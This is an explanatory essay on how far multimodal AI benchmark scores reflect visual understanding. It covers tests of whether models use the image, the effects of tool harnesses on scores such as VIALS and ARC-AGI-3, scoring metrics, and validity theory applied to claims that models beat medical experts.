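The researchers first needed examples of answers that a model gave when shown an image but did not base on it. Nobody can directly observe whether a model used the image, so they compared each response with one the same model gave without the image. If the answers matched and the wording was similar, they labelled the response "mirage-like". If the model responded without the image that it couldn't tell, they labelled its response to the real image "non-mirage-like". They set aside the unclear cases.

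Questions on different topics also differ in their wording, so a probe could learn the wording instead of whether a response is mirage-like. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, they used the two as a matched pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict from the model's internal vectors whether a response was mirage-like.

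Chance was 50%. On medical scans from VQA-RAD, the probe reached 72% to 75% on the two models' main internal states, and up to 81% on individual components of one of them. On MMMU-Pro it reached 58% to 68%. A classifier that received only the text of the responses reached 55% to 62% on these two benchmarks, so the internal vectors contain some information beyond that text.

A different probe reached 97% on VQA-RAD by using the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing the responses with and without the image, which makes that figure less impressive.

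The bigger difficulty is that the label doesn't show whether the model used the image. A model that gives the same answer with and without a scan may have guessed correctly without it and examined it when it was available. The probe can therefore learn to detect unchanged answers without detecting whether the model ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say that establishing a cause would require interventions on the model's internal states.

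He and Chen give another reason to be careful about inferring what a model detected from what it answered. They wrote questions about ordinary photographs that didn't contain the answer. Eight open models declined to answer only 11.4% of the time when asked these questions directly, but correctly said they were unanswerable 78% of the time when asked whether they could be answered. In one small model, the internal states during direct answering already separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. So a model may have the information that the picture doesn't contain the answer and still answer confidently. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answering too strongly.

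### When one image is enough

Some benchmarks ask questions about several images at once, such as what changed between two photographs. A blind test, which withholds every image, can fail to detect questions that don't require all the images, because a model that fails with none may still succeed with just one.

In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 32,688 such items from 19 public benchmarks. They first removed 545 items that four open models all answered correctly from a single image, whatever the order of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then independently answered each remaining item, once from the text alone and again with the numbered images, and named any single image that was enough to answer it. A person settled disagreements.

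| Finding | Share of items |
|---|---|
| One image settles the answer | 21.2% |
| The text alone settles the answer | 3.0% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 6.0% |
| Wrong label or faulty scoring | 2.1% |
| Duplicate of another item | 0.5% |
| Total that don't test reasoning across images as posed | 32.8% |

The count is cautious because it excludes questions that can be answered from one image or the text when the task is to find the right image or page. However, the verdicts involve judgement. On a sample of 1,000 items, human reviewers agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

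The audit concerns the items, so Cho and colleagues also tested what models do. They turned images grey instead of deleting them, which kept the layout of the prompt the same, and calculated

recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Recovery is the share of the accuracy gained from seeing all the images that a model still gains from seeing only one. If a model scores 40% with every image grey, 60% with all of them visible and 55% with one visible, its recovery is 15/20, or 0.75. Across 23 open models, median recovery was 0.78 on items the audit had removed because one image or the text was enough, and 0.18 on items that needed several images. The gap is partly expected from how the groups were chosen, but it confirms that the auditors' verdicts apply to other models.

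Wrong answers give a better clue to whether models combine images when they have to. For three models, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers on items that needed several images matched an answer the same model had given from a single image. A wrong option picked at random would have matched 46% to 53% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers excluded answers that the model also gave from the text alone.

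This suggests that the models often rely on one image even when the question requires more than one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that misreads the second photograph may make the same mistake whether or not it also uses the first.

### What would settle it for a given benchmark

Each item first needs a verdict on what it requires. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort items into four kinds: those that the text answers, those that the image answers, those that either answers and those that need both. They estimate a typical model's chance of being right with neither input (p₀), the image only (p_v), the text only (p_t) and both (p_vt). The evidence that an item needs both is

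p_vt − max(p_v, p_t)

and the evidence that the text is enough is p_t − max(p_v, p₀). Suppose the chances for the question about the drying mug are 25% with neither, 30% with the image, 70% with the text and 75% with both. The score for needing both is then only 5 points, against 40 for the text.

These estimates depend on the models tested. If the models are all bad at reading charts, the chart in a sound question will seem to contribute nothing. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues therefore combine the models' results with an estimate based on the item's content. Their method matched people's judgements better than earlier methods did, on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, including MMMU.

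Benchmark writers can run simple versions of these checks while building a benchmark. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this for a test of Polish language and culture, withholding the image in some runs and the question in others. If models answered an item correctly more than about 60% of the time with only the image and options, the team reviewed it and often replaced wrong options that were too implausible.

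A public benchmark can be split into folds, and a model can be tested on one fold without the images, before and after training on the others. The first score would show how much the model can get from the text now, and the second how much it could get after its developer has trained it on similar questions.

To establish whether a particular model used the image, one would need a second version of each image with a different answer. For the MMMU question about whether a finite automaton is minimal, where the answer is "yes", an expert could move one double circle so that two states become equivalent and the answer becomes "no". A model that worked from the first diagram should change its answer. A third version could show the same machine with its circles rearranged on the page, so the answer would still be "yes". If the model changes its answer there as well, it is reacting to any change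 in the picture.

Corrected for lucky guesses, the share of the model's right answers that pass both checks is a reasonable estimate of how much of its score came from the image. The test needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on closed models. *VisualFLIP* (2026) found that scoring altered pairs ranked models in nearly the same order as scoring single images, so the test would be more useful for measuring how much a score depends on the image than for finding the best model.

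Redrawing every diagram in MMMU-Pro would take a great deal of expert time, but a random sample of 200 questions would be enough. The estimated share of all questions on which a model passes both checks would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish between a model that gets most of its answers from the images and one that gets most of them from the text.

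## Whether a score belongs to the model or to the test setup

An ImageNet score came from one pass through one network, so it could be attributed to that network. The setup began to matter when researchers gave multimodal models the same test. LLaVA-OneVision's score on one set of photographs ranged from 43% to 62%, depending on how researchers matched its answers to the labels. A reasoning benchmark in 2026 involves far more setup. The model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, enlarge parts of the image, run code, search the web and attempt each item several times, and another model may grade the result. Researchers call the software that manages all this the harness, and replacing it can change a model's score by 40 points.

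### The same models with and without tools

VIALS is a benchmark of 161 questions about images that biologists and chemists work with, such as gels, plasmid maps and photographs of cells. Specialists wrote the questions and checked each other's answers. In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) first gave models only the image and the question. They then ran the same models as agents that could write code to crop, enlarge and measure the image. Each score is an average over three attempts.

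| Model | Harness for the run with tools | Without tools | With tools | Increase in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 24.4% | 64.2% | 182 times |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times |
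| Grok 4.6 | OpenCode | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | OpenCode | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place without tools but came fifth of seven when every model used the OpenCode harness. It scored almost nine points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same in OpenCode as in Anthropic's Claude Code.

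Lau and colleagues call the gain from tools a "perception gap". In their view, the models already have much of the scientific knowledge they need but can't read the images well enough to apply it. A language model classified 83% to 93% of each model's errors in the runs without tools as misreadings of the image, most often miscounts. The explanation is plausible, but the runs with tools also used far more tokens, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. A run with the same number of tokens and no tools would separate the two effects.

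Even in the test without tools, a model runs its network again for every token it writes, whereas an ImageNet classifier labels an image in a single pass. Kimi K3 used about 20,200 tokens per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol about 4,100. Written reasoning lets a model list the bands in a gel, count them and check the count, so the score depends on that reasoning as well as on what the encoder captured.

Enlarging an image can help because models such as Qwen3-VL use more visual tokens for larger images. Making each side four times as long gives the same spot about 16 times as many tokens, although it adds no detail. Using code changes the task more, because a program can count dark regions or compare their brightness, and the model then only has to interpret a number.

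The returned pictures may not explain all of the gain. In August 2026, Shao, Yang and colleagues let models request crops and zooms but replaced every returned image with a note that the output had been skipped. Their results suggest that most of the benefit comes from writing the request, which makes the model state where to look and what to look for. That can't be true of every item, since GPT-6 Astra could hardly have found the dropped handkerchief in the opera-glasses film without the enlarged picture. The benefit also varies between models. On VisualToolBench, an earlier test by Scale Labs, image tools helped OpenAI's models but not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

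### Three routes to protein spot 22

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis published *VIALS-AA*, its own version of the benchmark with the same 161 tasks. Every model runs in the company's harness, Stirrup, with code, image tools and up to 100 turns per task. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64% (103 tasks), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63% (101 tasks). With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of nearly four points, so the two models are effectively tied.

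Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also have similar scores, 60% and 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Models can work very differently on the same task. For example, one task shows a gel, which separates proteins by size, and asks for the molecular weight of the protein in spot 22. The vertical axis gives weights in kilodaltons (kDa).

GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked again and correctly answered 40–50 kDa. It took six turns and measured nothing.

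Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in 18 turns by measuring. It located the marks on the scale and the spot, then calculated the spot's weight from its height in the picture. The usual formula for a spot at height y between two marks is

log M = log M₁ + (y − y₁)/(y₂ − y₁) × (log M₂ − log M₁)

where M₁ and M₂ are the weights at the two marks and y₁ and y₂ are their heights. A spot halfway between marks at 40 and 60 kDa, for example, comes out at about 49. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 48.7 kDa for the spot and 53.0 kDa for the printed label "22" beside it.

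Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times over 27 turns, drew grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70 kDa. It apparently measured the label instead of the faint spot. Code can make a measurement very precise, but the right object still has to be identified.

### Models that can't take images

VIALS-AA also covers models that accept only text. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these models get the image file, Python with image-processing packages, and a program that reads printed text, but not the tool for viewing images.

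Running code on an image can be enough to answer some questions. Suppose the task is to count bacterial colonies on a plate. The model can write a program that separates dark pixels from light ones, groups the dark pixels that touch, and counts the groups. It then reports the total. The question already includes the fact that the picture shows colonies and the instruction to count them.

A right answer of this kind is evidence of programming skill and knowledge of laboratory images, but not of the sight needed for the kitchen photograph, where a model has to notice an upside-down mug that nobody has described. The method is also likely to fail when colonies overlap or a scratch on the plate looks like a colony. Models with vision have the same software packages, so some of their points may come from the same kind of program.

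The line between measuring an image and seeing it isn't perfectly sharp, though. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved a small picture of a playing card as a list of 45,000 colour values, without its width or height. They asked GPT-6 Astra what the file was and told it to use tools only to read the file. The model correctly guessed a playing card, "probably the Jack of Spades", and was right again when they made the picture slightly narrower. This shows that a model can recognise a picture without passing it through a vision encoder. However, they tested only one card, and GPT-6 Astra was trained on images, so a text-only model might not manage it.

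A text-only model can also answer questions about images if another model describes them in text. *SeeingEye* (2025) paired an 8-billion-parameter language model with a 3-billion-parameter vision model that did this. The pair beat a single 32-billion-parameter multimodal model on difficult knowledge questions, in tests that included MMMU. That score can't be credited to either model in the pair alone.

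### One run, any of three, all three

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. With three runs per item, there are three common ways to report the result. The average is the share of all attempts that are right. Pass@3 is the share of items with at least one right answer, and pass^3 is the share with three right answers.

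Suppose a model attempts four items three times each, getting the first right three times, the second twice, the third once and the fourth never. These 12 answers give three different scores, depending on the metric. The average is 50%, because six answers are right. Pass@3 is 75%, because three of the four items have at least one right answer. Pass^3 is 25%, because only one item was answered correctly all three times.

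If every attempt at every item had the same independent chance p of being right, the scores would be

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)³ and pass^3 = p³

In the VIALS runs without tools, the leading models averaged 26.5%. By these formulas, their pass@3 would be about 60% and their pass^3 about 2%. Lau and colleagues found that no model's pass@3 was much above 40%, while pass^3 came close to 17%. The models could therefore do some items fairly reliably and almost never got others right, so luck on each attempt doesn't fully explain their results.

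Artificial Analysis uses pass^3 as its main score for VIALS-AA, arguing that scientists can't rely on a result that changes between runs. This choice puts Kimi K3.1 Pro well behind GPT-6 Astra. Both models solve about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solves only 45% all three times, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. If a scientist could check answers easily, the two models would be about equally useful. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since several leading models gave the same wrong answer about the flag's direction on every attempt.

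The two VIALS studies calculate scores differently, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Claude Opus 5's 64.2% in August is an average, while Gemini 4 Carbon's 64% in November counts only tasks it answered correctly three times out of three. Gemini 4 Carbon's average must therefore be at least 64% and is almost certainly higher.

### A model as the judge

Exact matching can't mark "about 49 kDa" against a reference answer of "40–50 kDa", so both versions of VIALS use a language model as the judge. Using a model as the judge adds little error when answers are short. Lau and colleagues also had experts mark 4,685 responses, and the marks from their judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the experts' marks 99.9% of the time.

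The judge for VIALS-AA is GPT-6 Luna, which is also one of the models on the leaderboard. It compares a short reply with a reference answer, so it has little opportunity to favour its own answers. Marking longer work, such as the reports and slides in Google's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, depends more on judgement. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies for its own test of long business projects, to reduce bias toward any one family of models.

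### ARC-AGI-3

The largest effect of a harness on a well-known score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes to complete the levels with the number people need.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026 but does not show which harness produced each score. GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September, scored 99.9% with one harness and no more than 62.7% with another.

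ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
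|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score rises by 45 points between low and maximum reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly changes with the Provider Adapter. A likely reason is that the standard harness also tests note-taking, since a model that writes poor notes has to work out the game again. The adapter's best run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard harness's best run.

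These scores provide very little evidence about vision. ARC Prize accepts models that can't process images, so the games must be playable from text, although people play them by sight. GPT-6 Astra's notes refer to colours by number and to positions by coordinates, which is consistent with it receiving each frame as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize (2026) describes a midyear contest for open-source players whose winner turned the state of each game into Python variables and treated the game as a coding problem.

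Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's results list GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the July score came from the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The 7.78% is better compared with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% result, and ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score on the test wouldn't prove that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

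Small gaps at the top of ARC Prize's list could be luck, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon has 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, just behind GPT-6.2.

### When a search engine does the looking

Some visual benchmarks let the model search the web, for example to find out who founded the company whose logo appears in a photograph. In *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much five such benchmarks require models to look at the image. They gave models different combinations of the image, a search for matching images and a text search. In some runs, they replaced the image with another model's caption of it.

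| What the model had | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | FVQA | BrowseComp-VL | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: image only | 69.7% | 60.3% | 60.7% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: image and image search | 75.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: image and text search | 67.3% | 72.7% | 69.3% | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: caption and text search | 54.7% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
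| Tongyi DeepResearch: caption and text search | 46.3% | 60.7% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 45.0% |

Text search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than image search did on four of the five benchmarks. The questions often contain enough clues to find the answer through text alone. Tongyi DeepResearch, a text-only model given a caption and text search, scored slightly higher on three benchmarks than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the image and no search.

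A text search can only partly make up for not seeing the image. With text search available in both cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 6 and 26 points higher when given the image than when given a caption. Testing with the caption also isn't a true blind test, because another model wrote the caption from the image.

An image search with the whole picture often finds a near-identical copy on the web with the answer in its title, so the score depends partly on what the search engine has indexed. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues built 2,000 harder questions. Their annotators started from small regions of a picture and kept only objects that a search with the full image wouldn't easily identify. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.6% on these questions with image and text search. The new test may be too hard to show what vision contributes, since a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, did slightly better with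 a caption and text search (7.4%) than with the image and both searches (6.0%).

### Testing the system or testing the model

The case for testing the whole system is that people use whole systems. A laboratory that needs a protein's weight has no reason to care whether a vision encoder or a short program produced the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI has also argued that a benchmark never measures the model alone. No setup is neutral. For example, a harness that discards a model's reasoning after each move penalises models designed to keep it.

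ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for everyone. If each company uses its own harness, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

Lau and colleagues give a practical reason to test the model without tools. Drug researchers produce hundreds of thousands of images, and an agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens per image could be too slow and expensive. They add that scientists can answer these questions quickly just by looking, although their experts took 16 minutes on average, including time to write a justification.

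The cost argument has weakened since August. GPT-6.1 Sol costs about six cents per task on VIALS-AA, so 100,000 such tasks would cost about $6,000. The same number would cost $177,000 with Grok 4.7, the most expensive model in the comparison. The need for speed can still rule out tools, for instance in an app that describes a street to a blind person walking along it.

Someone choosing a product should therefore look at system scores, preferably from the harness they plan to use and with the cost included. System scores are also right for judging what AI can do at its best, since users will give models whatever tools help. A researcher testing whether a new encoder or training method improved a model needs a fixed, simple harness, and so does anyone comparing models over several years.

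Neither kind of score is quite right for a claim about sight, because a system with tools can measure an image without seeing it, and a model without tools can still guess from the text. One extra run of VIALS-AA could provide better evidence. Artificial Analysis already withholds the image-viewing tool from text-only models, and it could do the same with Gemini 4 Carbon while leaving the code tools in place. The drop in the score would show how much viewing the images adds to what a program can measure.

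## What a score can say about understanding

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark that involves counting objects in 500 photographs. Its developer could say that the model answered 90% of these items correctly, that it would do about as well on similar items, that it can count what it sees, or that it understands what it sees. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and the score alone supports only the first.

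Exam boards have the same problem, since they set a few dozen questions and then certify that somebody knows chemistry.

### From a score to an ability

Validity theory, a part of educational testing, deals with what people may conclude from a score. Michael Kane, one of its main theorists, treats any use of a score as an argument with a series of steps from the answers to a claim. If any step fails, the argument no longer supports the claim. Researchers therefore validate a particular reading of the scores rather than the test itself. A benchmark can be good evidence that one model counts objects better than another without being good evidence that either understands a scene.

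| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence needed beyond the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered these items | The reference answers and the marking are right | Checks of the labels, the marking and the harness |
| It would answer others like them | The items are a fair sample, and the model hadn't met them in training | Fresh items, a margin of error, checks for leaked answers |
| It has the named ability | The items require that ability, cover its main parts and reward little else | Blind tests, altered images, agreement with other tests of the ability, success outside the test |
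| It understands what it sees | Some account of what understanding is | Depends on the account |

Generalising from these items to similar ones is partly a statistical problem. For a model with accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.3 points for 90% on 500 photographs. But the formula assumes that the photographs are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to make claims about. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes conclusions about other tasks the syllabus would have allowed from conclusions about competence in the wider subject. A good sample of the syllabus supports only the first kind, so the second needs evidence that test performance reflects performance in real life. The primer *Validation of educational assessments* lists a realistic test setting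 as one example of such evidence.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can mismeasure the ability it is named after. It can be too narrow, like a counting test with no more than five objects in any photograph. Its scores can also depend on something other than that ability, such as knowing that people usually photograph mugs in twos and threes. Messick thought every test had both faults to some degree, and advised researchers to look for and try to rule out rival explanations of a score.

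Low scores need the same care in interpretation. A child who does badly on a dictated spelling test may be able to spell the words but have trouble hearing them.

### A claim to beat medical experts

A typical claim is that a model's visual understanding exceeds that of experts because it beats them on a benchmark. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to saying this about OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. On the image questions in MedXpertQA, GPT-5 scored 70.0% on those classed as "reasoning" and 74.4% on those classed as "understanding", compared with 45.8% and 45.0% for people. Wang and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 appears to combine text and images in a way that "even experienced clinicians struggle to match". GPT-5 is now an old model, but the same claim about a newer one would need the same evidence.

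GPT-5 clearly answered more of these questions correctly than humans did, with an overall score of 72.2% against 45.5%. With about 2,000 questions, the standard error is only one percentage point. The reported lead is slightly too large, because GPT-5's score is a plain average of the two categories, while the human score appears to give more weight to reasoning, which has more questions. With the same weighting, GPT-5 would score about 71%.

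It is less clear that GPT-5 would do as well on similar questions. Wang and colleagues also gave it 251 yes-or-no questions about medical scans from VQA-RAD. It scored 70.9%, only one point above the older GPT-4o, which it had beaten by 26 to 29 points on MedXpertQA's image questions. The standard error on 251 questions is about three points, too small for chance to explain the absence of a 26-point improvement.

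In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave GPT-5 harder tests, using image questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. MedXpertQA also draws on NEJM's questions.

| Change to the test | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA questions, images removed | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM questions, images removed | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image, images removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
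| 40 NEJM questions, new image that makes a different option correct | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop on the 40 questions as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored far lower than GPT-5, which chose the newly correct option about half the time. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

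GPT-5's correct guesses without the image apparently depended on clues in the original set of options. In another check on the 175 questions, where random guessing would score 20%, the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that GPT-5's *visual* understanding is better than that of experts. In the Stanford study of missing images, the slightly newer GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% on MedXpertQA's image questions without the images, nearly as much as people scored with them. Wang and colleagues don't report a score for people without the images, so GPT-5's lead could come mostly from knowing more medicine.

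The human scores also came from people who did not yet have a medical licence, so they are weak evidence of how experienced clinicians would do. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) also selected the questions in *MedXpertQA* for difficulty, cutting 10,868 image questions to 2,125 with two filters. The first used people's past answers, and the second used the answers of eight AI models. The first filter lowered the human score by keeping questions that people tend to get wrong. The second lowered the scores of models available at the time, but GPT-5 did not exist yet.

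A model that beats experts on one medical test may not beat them on another, even when neither test includes images. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the strongest of 14 language models with published expert scores on three text-only tests. The model beat the experts by 7.7 points on questions from the US medical licensing exam. It led by 3.6 points on a second test, barely outside the margin of error, and scored below them on the third.

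The evidence supports the claim that GPT-5 beat medical trainees on MedXpertQA, but Wang and colleagues warn that such tests leave out much of the complexity and uncertainty of medical practice.

### Can any benchmark measure general ability?

Better questions and a better human baseline would strengthen a claim about medical images. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no such improvement could turn a benchmark into a measure of general ability. Their title refers to a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms turn out to be arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see a dataset as similarly limited to what its builders happened to choose.

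ImageNet's creators presented it as an unusually comprehensive picture of the visual world, and Fei-Fei Li later described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". But its classes came from WordNet, which linguists had built for other purposes, and its photographs tend to have the object in the centre. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Researchers who repeated the image searches in Hindi found very different pictures for words such as "wedding" and "spice".

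A high ImageNet score therefore shows that a system can recognise these classes in this kind of photograph. The PaLI-3 experiment supports the argument because the encoders that did better at labelling did worse at reading text and locating objects.

Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger dataset would solve the problem. They recommend benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks. To study broader abilities, they suggest systematically designed test items, error analysis, and experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

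One reply is that a test can be informative without including everything. A poll of a thousand people can describe a country's opinions, and a varied set of benchmarks might do the same for visual ability.

Some evidence from language models supports this reply. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The capability benchmarks tended to rank the models in similar orders, so a model's results on several of them help predict its rank on another.

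The same results cast doubt on whether the benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. Rankings on "reasoning" tests matched rankings on "knowledge" tests about as well as they matched rankings on other "reasoning" tests. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring method than if they shared a named ability. BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. General ability may explain much of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove its effect.

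Polling is also an imperfect comparison because pollsters know roughly who lives in the country and can sample them at random, whereas nobody has a list of all visual tasks. Raji and colleagues' other main case is the language benchmark GLUE, whose developers chose its tasks from 30 proposals they had gathered by informally asking colleagues. A broad set of tests can therefore show that one model is generally better than another, but it is much weaker evidence that either has general visual understanding.

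### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark builders provide the evidence that validity theory calls for. They searched papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Benchmarks with images were eligible.

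| What the benchmark's builders did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

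When the builders gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. The percentages are approximate because reviewers often have to use judgement. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of the best-known ones.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative items, and acknowledge the limits of material they reuse. They should also prepare for answers leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

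The advice on reused material applies to the many benchmarks that borrow exam questions. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to calculate with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Exam diagrams may cause a similar problem for visual benchmarks, because textbook illustrators draw them to be clear. A model that reads them well could still struggle with a photograph of a messy whiteboard.

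### Two views of understanding

Even if a benchmark followed all eight recommendations and a model matched people on it, researchers would still disagree about whether the model understands images.

One view is that reliable and flexible performance is all there is to test. Alan Turing took a similar approach in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. Supporters of this view point out that we judge each other's understanding by what we say and do, without inspecting anyone's brain. They would want a model to succeed on new images, in different formats and on unusual cases. A model that can tell that a mug is upside down should also be able to say what would happen if someone poured coffee onto it. They wouldn't mind whether the model examined the photograph with a vision encoder or a program, as long as it kept giving good answers.

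The other view is that how a model produces its answers also matters. A student who has memorised the answer key can get full marks without understanding the subject. Bean and colleagues take this position for many of the abilities that benchmarks are supposed to measure, and warn that even partly memorised answers can invalidate a result. Supporters of this view would want evidence that the test items weren't in the training data and that the relevant part of the image caused the answer. They would give more weight to experiments that change a model's internal state than to another high score.

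Someone who cares only about performance can reply that new questions would expose the student with the answer key. New questions often expose models too, so both sides have reason to want tests with altered images. They would still disagree about a model that passed every test anyone could think of but worked in a way that seemed nothing like understanding.

Anyone who holds the process view has to specify which processes count, and intuitions about this can be wrong because a method that solves a task may not be the only one that can. Some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback connections, through which later stages of a network influence earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary.

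### Comparing people and models under equal conditions

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that a model's strange mistakes, which people often cite as proof that it doesn't see as humans do, may reflect the conditions of the test. The paper distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

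Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with an example from image classifiers.

Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a classifier call a cat a dog. This difference between classifiers and people may be less deep than it looks, because the classifier gets every pixel exactly, while a person's eye blurs fine detail. One team gave classifiers a similar limit by first passing images through a model of the retina, then designed changes that still fooled them. The altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a brief glance.

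Researchers can also give people a machine's limits. Classifiers confidently label some patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel". People wouldn't normally say that, but an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from such labels, their choices matched the classifier's more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison between people and a classifier sometimes requires different images for each. People's ability to recognise an object in a small crop of a photograph drops suddenly once the crop gets too small, whereas a classifier's accuracy on the same crops declines gradually. But the researchers had chosen those crops by testing people. With crops chosen by testing the classifier, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

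Some differences remain under fair conditions. Nine image networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone considered this good evidence of a real difference between people and those networks, which are much older than today's multimodal models.

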